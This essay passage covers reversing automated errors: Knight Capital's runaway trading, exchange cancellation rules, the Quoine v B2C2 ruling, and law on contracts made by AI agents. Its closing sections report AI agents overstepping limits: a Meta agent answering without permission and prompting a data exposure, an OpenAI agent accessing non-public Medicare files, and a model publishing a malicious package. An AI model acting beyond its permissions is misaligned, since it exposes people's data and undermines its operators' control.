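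Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router took in each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The NYSE was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

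Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

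When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth, because the previous version contained Power Peg and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set. Going back to the previous version is normally a sensible response to a bad software update, but here, as with an undo command in the Git tests, it went wrong in an unusual situation.

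In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight made the opposite trades. The next day it announced that it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione as *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012). The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, or roughly 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. Knight probably lost money because its own buying had pushed up the prices of many stocks and it then had to sell the shares for less, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*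 (2012).

Knight's mistaken trades fit Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, hard to recover, better than R2. An opposite trade resembles the compensation in R2, but that class requires a cost that is bounded and knowable in advance. Knight could not know what the market would pay for the shares it had bought, and the cost of buying back the shares it had sold short had no upper limit, because a share price can keep rising.

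### Why only six stocks

The NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks that morning and cancelled trades in six of them, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. NPR reported that the exchange would cancel trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price.

One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose as high as $14.76. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, the NYSE cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, so a purchase at $4.67 stood. Knight had not moved the price nearly that far in most other stocks. The SEC found moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the trading. Sales to Knight at 15% above the opening price stood, and the sellers kept the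 money.

Knight wanted the exchange to cancel more trades, but the SEC refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, later said "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses". Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and a group of firms led by Jefferies rescued the company. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the orders they send to the market.

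Schapiro's firmness dated back to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Boston Beer, which had been trading at $56, fell as low as one cent before closing at $55.82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). Late that day the exchanges announced that they would cancel trades made during a 20-minute period at prices 60% or more away from the last price before that period.

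Traders had not known about that cut-off when they traded. Someone might have bought 1,000 Boston Beer shares at $20 during the crash and sold them minutes later at $50, for a profit of $30,000. With $56 as the reference price, the cut-off was $22.40, so the exchange would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have had to deliver 1,000 shares they no longer owned. Buying them at the closing price would have turned the profit into a loss of $5,820.

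A trader who expects this has good reason not to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. That is the main argument for protecting counterparties and for setting the thresholds in advance. *SEC* (2012), a news item from the law firm CMS, reports that Schapiro credited rules adopted after the flash crash with giving the market certainty about which of Knight's trades the exchanges could cancel.

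Fixed thresholds also mean that exchanges don't have to investigate what each counterparty knew. The appeals court in the Revlon case asked whether a prudent lender would have checked before keeping the money, and courts ask similar questions about mistaken contracts. An exchange could not do that for 4 million trades, so it relies on the price instead. It reasonably assumes that someone who sells at 30% above the usual price should suspect a mistake, though the cutoff between $4.67 and $4.68 is arbitrary.

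### The rule now in force

Since 2012, US exchanges have come to rely more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them. During regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time, they use price bands, which set a range around a stock's recent price and block trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange must pause trading. Trades inside the bands stand, with few exceptions, according to the Texas Stock Exchange's notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (July 2026). An exchange can review a trade if, for example, the bands were unavailable or the trade took place during an official halt. The notice describes the rule as harmonised with those of other US exchanges.

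As recently as 2020, FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, could still void ordinary regular-hours trades at prices 3% to 10% from the last one, depending on the share price. Now it mostly uses numerical thresholds outside regular hours. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades made away from the exchanges, sets them as follows:

| Situation outside regular hours | Distance from the reference price at which a trade counts as "clearly erroneous" |
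|---|---|
| Share price up to $25 | 20% |
| Share price above $25 and up to $50 | 10% |
| Share price above $50 | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks affected within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks affected within five minutes | 30% |

The reference price is normally that of the last sale before the disputed trade. Under the last row, whoever makes a larger mistake can have less protection. A trade in a single $60 stock qualifies for cancellation when the price is 6% off, but the same trade must be 30% off if the mistake affects twenty stocks at once. FINRA reasons that an event of that size may involve so many trades that the market needs them to become final immediately.

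In a hypothetical example, two AI agents buy a stock at 6 p.m. that last sold for $40. The threshold for voiding a trade at that hour and price is 10%, or $4. The first agent buys 100 shares at $44.50, which is 11.25% too high, so FINRA can void the trade and save the agent's owner from overpaying by $450. The second agent, asked to buy 100 shares, buys 10,000 at $43.50. That price is only 8.75% too high, so the trade stands under the threshold test, although the owner has overpaid by $35,000 and has 9,900 shares too many. The officer who decides has some discretion and can also consider factors such as a system malfunction or fresh news. At 11 a.m., with the price bands working, neither trade would normally be open to review.

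The size of the order and the reason for it don't matter under this test. If an agent confuses two companies with similar names and buys shares in the wrong one at the market price, the trade doesn't count as erroneous, and the owner's only remedy is to sell the shares.

Exchange rules generally require the broker to request a review within 30 minutes of the trade. The request must include the trade's details and the reason for calling it an error. An officer of the exchange decides, and the exchange notifies the other side. At FINRA, an officer can also act without a request, generally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade and no later than the start of trading the next day. The losing side can usually appeal, but not against a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with an exchange.

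Those deadlines will matter more as overnight trading expands. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026) describes how Nasdaq will apply its clearly erroneous rules at night. If an agent makes a bad trade at 3 a.m., its owner may well be asleep and miss the deadline.

Price bands will also apply to trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), with an expected start date of 6 December 2026. The bands will generally extend 20% beyond the evening's reference prices, which is wider than some of the thresholds for cancelling a trade. If a stock closed at $100 and is still selling for that, a purchase at $110 would fall inside the bands but would be more than 6% from the last sale, so an exchange could still cancel it.

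### Two typing errors

On 8 December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a newly listed staffing company, for ¥610,000. The trader instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 each, more than 40 times as many as existed. Mizuho noticed quickly and tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's software blocked the cancellation, and the firm lost a large sum as a result.

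Mizuho bought back as many shares as it could. It could not deliver the rest because they did not exist. The buyers instead received ¥912,000 in cash for each missing share, well above what they had paid. They kept their gains, and Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion. Mizuho sued the exchange, and in 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded it about ¥10.7 billion, roughly a quarter of its loss. The court held the exchange partly responsible because it had failed to halt trading, and an appeal court upheld the award.

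Citigroup's error on 2 May 2022 was potentially far larger. A London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two UK regulators that fined Citigroup, explains why the trader missed the mistake. The trader checked only the field that should have shown the order's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by −1 and displayed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute".

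A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them without reading them, and did. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, traces what happened to the rest of the order:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked before trading began | $255 billion |
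| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while trading was under way | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, which left time to cancel most of the order. Neither monitoring team alerted the trader. While the shares were selling, staff on one of the desks were searching newswires to explain the fall in prices. The trader noticed at 9:07, when a screen showed a fast-growing negative position instead of a large positive one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million, more than the trading loss.

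### What cancelling a trade cannot undo

The FCA found that a leading index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of Citigroup's sales. It described the fall as coinciding with the sales rather than caused by them. Nobody else trading that morning could have known that a typing error was involved. Some would have sold to limit their losses, and others adjusted their hedges.

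An investor might have bought shares with borrowed money, under terms that let the broker sell them if their value fell too far. A 4% fall could have triggered that sale, and prices recovered minutes later. Even if the exchanges had cancelled all of Citigroup's trades, the investor would still have lost the shares, because the broker would have sold them to a different buyer in a separate, valid trade at the market price.

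Cancelling the investor's sale too would pass the problem to the buyer, who may have resold the shares by then. Later work caused the same problem in the file and database tests, but here thousands of people are making changes without knowing that anything went wrong. Exchanges cannot merge the two histories as Git might, because nobody knows what each trader would have done without the mistaken order.

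The SEC found the same kind of effect in Knight's case, where the erroneous trades gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have received and others better ones. An investor who bought Wizzard at $4.60 as it climbed that morning was just below the NYSE's cut-off for cancelling trades, so the purchase stood even though the stock had opened at about $3.60.

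## Quoine v B2C2 and the legal unwinding of automated deals

US exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades because their members agree beforehand to rules that allow it. The Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had no such rule when it reversed several wildly mispriced trades in April 2017. Like Bithumb, Quoine could easily reverse them in its own database. But B2C2, which had gained from the trades, sued, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had broken its contract.

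### 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a platform where customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the platform's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and placed these offers. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update Quoter, which could no longer collect prices and stopped making new offers. Staff received no error message because that notification was switched off.

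Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining offers. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform checked whether they could repay by using the available offers to price their debts. With so few offers left, it classified them as unable to repay, so it automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

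That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software ran with little human intervention. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the platform. Its main author, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04. Around midnight on 19 April, the two customers' accounts paid 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. The platform didn't check whether customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned 13.5.

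Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries. By then, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine pointed to a statement it had posted on its website a month earlier, which reserved the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges agreed that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. Under the terms customers had accepted, a filled order was irreversible, and the judges held that this applied to Quoine too.

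That left the law of mistake, which doesn't normally undo a contract when only one side was mistaken, because otherwise people couldn't rely on agreements. In Singapore, however, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when the other side actually knew about a mistake over a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. In the *Digilandmall* case, decided in 2005, an online shop had listed printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six people had ordered 1,606 of them overnight. The court found that they knew the price was a mistake, so the shop didn't have to deliver.

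In Quoine's case, nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether Boonen, who wrote the winning side's program, knew or should have known when he wrote it that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, so someone who discovers a fault and lets a program exploit it can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote it.

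Boonen passed this test. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions. Boonen had even lowered it, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He hadn't known about Quoter's failure, and his email didn't count against him because he sent it after the trades. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The two customers had been wrong about how the platform would behave, but the programs had traded at exactly the prices they were written to accept.

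The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost at once that nothing in the wider market explained the price. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a gain it had immediately recognised as the result of an error. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, partly because nobody had suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or anyone who had bought the bitcoin in good faith.

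The majority gave more weight to certainty, reasoning that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. That fairly describes automated trading, but it is a less persuasive reason to uphold a trade when the price is 250 times the market rate and the platform acts within a day. Mance's approach seems better on these facts, though it would be harder to apply to a price only 20% from the market, since reasonable traders could disagree about whether that was a mistake.

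### When nobody wrote the choice down

The majority's test depends on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. Someone had typed the number 10, and a court could ask why. An agent built on a language model usually has no line of code that sets the price. If a seller tells its agent to get the best price it can, and the agent offers one ether for 10 bitcoin to a customer's malfunctioning program, the programmer could be the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent or the seller who typed the instruction. None of them had this offer in mind, so on a literal reading of the test, the seller would almost always keep the money.

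Two academics whom the court cited, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They also recognised that if nobody's knowledge counted, anyone who traded through a program would be immune to the law of mistake. The majority replied that the programmer needs to have foreseen only the type of mistake, not its details. That answer works when someone deliberately wrote a trap, but not when an agent finds an opportunity that nobody foresaw.

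The harder case is when an agent leaves evidence by writing out its reasoning before it acts, as many do. Suppose a seller's agent notes that the buyer's price must be a typing error and then accepts it. If an employee did this, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the seller's, but it is an open question whether a court would treat a program's notes the same way. Thorley wrote in the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), that he expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

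The UN's trade law commission considered writing a rule for deciding what a person using an automated system intended or knew, but left the question to judges because contract law varies so much between countries. According to the commission's official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), one suggestion was to infer intention or knowledge from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it to use. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought without first identifying a programmer.

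### The American and UN rules

Most US states have had a statute on automated contracts for two decades. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. That definition is broad enough to cover B2C2's software and a modern AI agent.

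Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing it will complete a purchase. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

Section 10 covers changes and errors that occur when one party sends an electronic record, such as an order, to the other. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is one state's version. The section has four parts:

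1. If the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it.
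3. In all other cases, the ordinary law applies, including the law of mistake and any contract between the parties.
4. The parties can't change the second and third rules by agreement.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the commission adopted in July 2024, is newer and was written with AI in mind, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL law and related UN texts. Under article 7 of the UNCITRAL law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

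Article 8 provides a way out, but countries can choose to leave it out when they enact the law. The other party to a contract can't rely on an automated system's action if both of these conditions hold, in the light of all the circumstances:

- The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

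The parties can agree otherwise. The article also covers systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, whereas the Singapore majority found no relevant mistake in programs that had behaved as written. The article doesn't specify when the other party must have known. The timing could decide the outcome in Quoine's case, because B2C2 knew by 6:15 the next morning but probably not at midnight.

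### Ten lamps or a thousand

Suppose the owner of a 12-room hotel tells an AI agent to order 10 lamps at $30 each, and the agent orders 1,000. The wholesaler's website accepts the order automatically and charges the hotel $30,000 instead of $300. The owner notices the next morning. (The case is invented.)

Under section 14 of UETA, the two programs have probably formed a contract. The drafters' comment on section 10 gives a similar example, in which a buyer's computer system turns an order for 100 widgets into an order for 1,000. The drafters call this a change, but a change alone doesn't cancel the order. The hotel could get out of the contract if the two businesses had agreed that the wholesaler would confirm any order above 100 lamps and the wholesaler had not done so.

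The second rule probably wouldn't help. It would protect an owner who typed two extra zeros into a website with no review page, because the owner would be dealing with the wholesaler's electronic agent, but here the hotel's own agent made the error. The owner could argue that the agent is only a tool, like a keyboard, so its error counts as the owner's. Even if a court accepted this, the claim would fail if the website had shown the agent a review page.

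That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. Many US courts let someone out of a contract over their own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake has a serious effect and they did not take on the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A wholesaler has little reason to suspect a mistake when a new customer orders 1,000 lamps at the normal price. The owner of a small hotel has a much better case if the wholesaler's records show that the hotel has bought only 15 lamps in five years.

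Article 8 leads to a similar result, because the wholesaler's knowledge again matters most. The owner must also show that the hotel could not reasonably have expected the order. That is easy enough if the agent has always worked well, but harder if its maker had warned that it sometimes misreads quantities. The guide notes that information about how a system works may be relevant, so the more honestly a company describes its agent's faults, the harder it may be for a customer to argue that an error was unexpected.

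A mistaken price is easier to detect than a mistaken quantity. Any trader could see that 10 bitcoin was too much for one ether, but only someone who knows the hotel could see that 1,000 lamps is too many. Neither UETA nor article 8 would cut the order to ten lamps. If the owner gets out of the contract, the two sides need a new one for the ten lamps.

### Five ways to undo the deal

Mistake is one of several ways out of the contract, and often not the easiest. The table lists five, with the cost of each for the lamps.

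| Route | When it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The wholesaler knew or should have known | Mostly the wholesaler, which refunds the money and loses the sale |
| Contract term | The terms allow cancellation or returns | As the terms provide: a 15% restocking fee on 990 lamps would cost the hotel $4,455 |
| Statutory right to withdraw | The buyer is a consumer with such a right; a hotel is not | Mostly the seller, though the buyer usually pays to send the goods back |
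| Consent | The wholesaler agrees | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
| Restitution | No valid contract entitles the wholesaler to the money | The wholesaler repays money it was never owed |

If none of them works, the hotel keeps the lamps. Reselling 990 of them at $18 each would leave it with a loss of $11,880.

A return policy is usually the best option because the buyer doesn't have to prove anything about the agent, and a right to withdraw has the same advantage. In the European Union, consumers who buy online generally have 14 days after delivery to withdraw for any reason, and since June 2026 traders have had to let them do so on their websites. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but can deduct money if the buyer has used the goods more than necessary to inspect them. The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, or flights and hotel rooms booked for particular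 dates, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent booked a hotel for the wrong weekend.

The United States has no general equivalent. The federal three-day cooling-off rule covers door-to-door sales and similar cases, but not purchases made entirely online.

Consent matters because many disputes over small sums never reach a lawyer. A wholesaler that hopes to keep the hotel's business may cancel the order without charge if it hasn't packed the lamps. It has much less reason to do so if it has already shipped them, or if lamp prices have fallen.

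Restitution is the legal duty to return a benefit that one has no right to keep. Citibank based its claim against Revlon's lenders on it. Restitution rarely helps with a mistaken order, because a valid contract entitles the seller to the money. The Singapore judges rejected Quoine's claim for that reason. Restitution works better when an agent pays the same bill twice, because no contract entitles the supplier to the second payment.

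The Singapore judgment describes a Canadian case in which a company called Copytrack meant to send an investor some of its own tokens but sent much more valuable ether. The investor passed the ether on, and in 2018 a court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover it. But the right to trace a cryptocurrency is useful only if the company can find out who holds it now.

### Chatbots and retailers' terms

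A company may also want to escape its own program's statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare, and Air Canada refused the refund.

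Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It awarded him C$650.88, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

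The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, though lawyers often cite the decision as proof that an AI system can bind a company. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Still, the result fits article 7 of the Model Law, which attributes a system's output to the person who uses it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the airline's argument harder to use there, because a company sued for causing harm with AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

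Terms like Target's, which treat an agent's purchase as authorised by the customer, apply the same principle to shoppers. They may change little, because article 7 and the ordinary law would probably attribute the purchase to the customer anyway. An authorised purchase can still be a mistake, so if Target knew that a customer didn't want 1,000 lamps, the term alone shouldn't defeat a claim of mistake. The customer could also use the store's ordinary return policy.

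Even so, a retailer could write a much stricter term, such as one making all purchases by agents final. A US customer without a statutory right to withdraw would then have little left except a claim of mistake. Drafters are trying to write fairer terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft prepared for the European Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms. The institute had not approved it as of May 2026. In 2025 the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers, but like the Model Law, they bind nobody until legislators act on them.

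No appellate court appears to have decided yet whether someone can legally undo a purchase that a language-model agent made by mistake, so lawyers have to reason from cases about simpler programs, such as Quoine v B2C2.

### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for holding the hotel to its order is that the hotel could have prevented the mistake most easily. Its owner chose the agent and could have set a spending limit, while the wholesaler saw only an ordinary order. The wholesaler may also have relied on the order by turning away another buyer or buying more stock.

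An easy escape would also invite abuse. If lamp prices fell from $30 to $25 a week after the order, a hotel that had wanted 1,000 could claim it had told its agent to buy only 10, then save $4,950 by buying the other 990 elsewhere. If prices rose, it would keep the order. The wholesaler would find the claim hard to disprove, because the instruction would be in the hotel's own records.

But this argument is much weaker when the owner complains before the wholesaler has acted on the order. If the lamps are still on the shelf and the price hasn't moved, cancelling the order deprives the wholesaler of a sale it had no reason to expect, while enforcing it costs the hotel thousands of dollars. Mance made a similar point about B2C2, which stood to gain about 3,080 bitcoin by accident.

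A reasonable compromise would let the owner cancel by giving prompt notice and proof of the original instruction, if the hotel paid whatever the order had already cost the wholesaler. UETA's second rule is already close to this for individuals. It requires prompt notice and the return of the goods, but it doesn't make the buyer cover the seller's costs. The proof would have to come from records that the hotel can't edit, such as a log kept by the agent's provider. Otherwise, dishonest buyers would have the free choice described above.

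### What a court cannot give back

Although B2C2 won, Thorley refused its request for the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that handing over the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left B2C2 with a claim for money and put off deciding the amount. At market prices, the 3,092 bitcoin were worth roughly $3.7 million on the night of the trades and about $12 million when he ruled in March 2019, so the amount depends heavily on the date a court chooses for valuing them.

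A ruling for Quoine would not have restored the original state either. The buyers on the nine other exchanges would have kept the bitcoin that B2C2's software had sold them, since they had paid for it in good faith. B2C2 would have had to cover those sales from its own holdings or buy replacements, perhaps at a higher price. The dispute also took almost three years.

Money is an even poorer substitute when the other side has acted on the deal in ways that don't appear in anyone's accounts. If the wholesaler had turned away a second hotel to fill the mistaken order, a court could make the first hotel pay for the lost sale. But the second hotel would still have opened without its lamps, and it would have no claim against anyone because it never had a contract.

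## Security settings that left data open

When a wrong setting exposes private data, the owner may never learn whether anyone took it, whereas a mistaken trade leaves a record of who bought what that both sides can refer to in a dispute. In June 2023 Microsoft closed a link that for almost three years had let anyone who found it read about 38 terabytes of internal files.

Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link opened the whole storage account instead of just the models. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. Visitors could also change and delete files, so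 an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models that other researchers were downloading. The exposure was a human mistake and did not involve an AI agent.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Replacing the key that signed such a link takes moments, but it also disables every other link signed with that key, so the owner has a reason to check first what else will stop working.

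Disabling the link kept out only later visitors. To make the data secret again, Microsoft would have had to find and delete every copy that earlier visitors had made. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the exposure had put no customers at risk, because the private data came from two former employees and their workstations. It did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

### The exposure window

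The exposure window is the time during which data or access is open to people who should not have it. For the Microsoft link, it ran from 20 July 2020 to 24 June 2023, or 1,069 days. The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, after 442 days, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051. One of Microsoft's own scans of public code also found the link, but someone wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

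A simple model shows why the length matters. Suppose that people who would copy the data arrive at an average rate of *r* an hour, and that each arrives independently of the others. The chance that nobody has copied it after *t* hours is then

$$P(\text{no copy}) = e^{-rt}.$$

Owners rarely know *r*, but one incident gives a rough figure for a very public place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 systems downloaded and ran a malicious software package in roughly an hour, after an Anthropic model had published it by mistake. At 15 an hour, the chance that nobody comes is *e*^−2.5, or about 8%, in a ten-minute window and *e*^−30, or less than one in a trillion, in a two-hour window. The other two rates in the table are invented, for places that fewer people watch.

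| Average rate of copying | Chance of no copy after ten minutes | Chance of no copy after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 an hour | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1 an hour | 85% | 14% |
| 1 a day | 99% | 92% |

The figure of 15 comes from one incident, and at least some of the systems were automatic scanners that install new packages to check them. A leaked password might attract more visitors or far fewer. The visits may also not have been independent. If the 15 systems belonged to just three companies, each reacting once, the rate would be 3 an hour, and the chance of ten minutes without a visit would rise from 8% to 61%. But scanners that watch for new items tend to come early, which would make the first ten minutes more dangerous than average.

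The model is more convincing for long windows, where its result depends little on the rate. Even if people found the Microsoft link and copied the files at an average rate of only one person a year, the chance that nobody did so in 1,069 days would be about 5%.

### What an owner can replace

Some stolen secrets, such as passwords, become useless once the owner changes them, so nobody needs to find the thief's copy. However, the thief keeps whatever they read while the old password still worked.

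How far the harm from a data breach can be reversed depends on the type of data exposed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists past breaches in Australia that show this. Origin Energy, an electricity and gas supplier, exposed the card and bank account details of around 900,000 people, and banks can issue new cards and account numbers. The phone company Optus exposed passport numbers, which a government can replace, and home addresses, which most people won't change because of a leak. The health insurer Medibank exposed personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million people, whose medical histories can't be replaced.

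A leak of unpublished work or model weights, like a leak of medical records, can't be fully undone. A rival who has read an unpublished result can't forget it, although a court might stop them from using it. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't switch off a leaked copy, though it can train a better model.

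Other secrets expire on their own. A company's quarterly results are sensitive only until it publishes them. If they leak an hour early, the company loses only an hour of secrecy, though a trader could still make a lot of money in that time.

### Meta's two hours

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive user and company data to colleagues who weren't authorised to see it. The Guardian (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed the leak. The engineer had asked for help on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent answered without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relied on earlier reporting by The Information.

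The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* reports that the exposure lasted "nearly two hours", while ITPro reports over two hours. Meta rated it a "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, and carried out a security review.

A Meta spokesperson told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled" and that a human could also have given bad advice. The first claim leaves open that employees saw the data, since they could have read a record without misusing it. Still, Meta was better placed than Microsoft had been to contain the exposure, because only its own staff could have seen the data. Meta knows who they are, can ask them to delete copies and can discipline those who refuse.

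Under Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration, whether closing the access undid the mistake depends on who counts as an outside party. Meta might reasonably regard an engineer on another team as an insider, but a user whose records that engineer had read would probably disagree.

### The Medicare files

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

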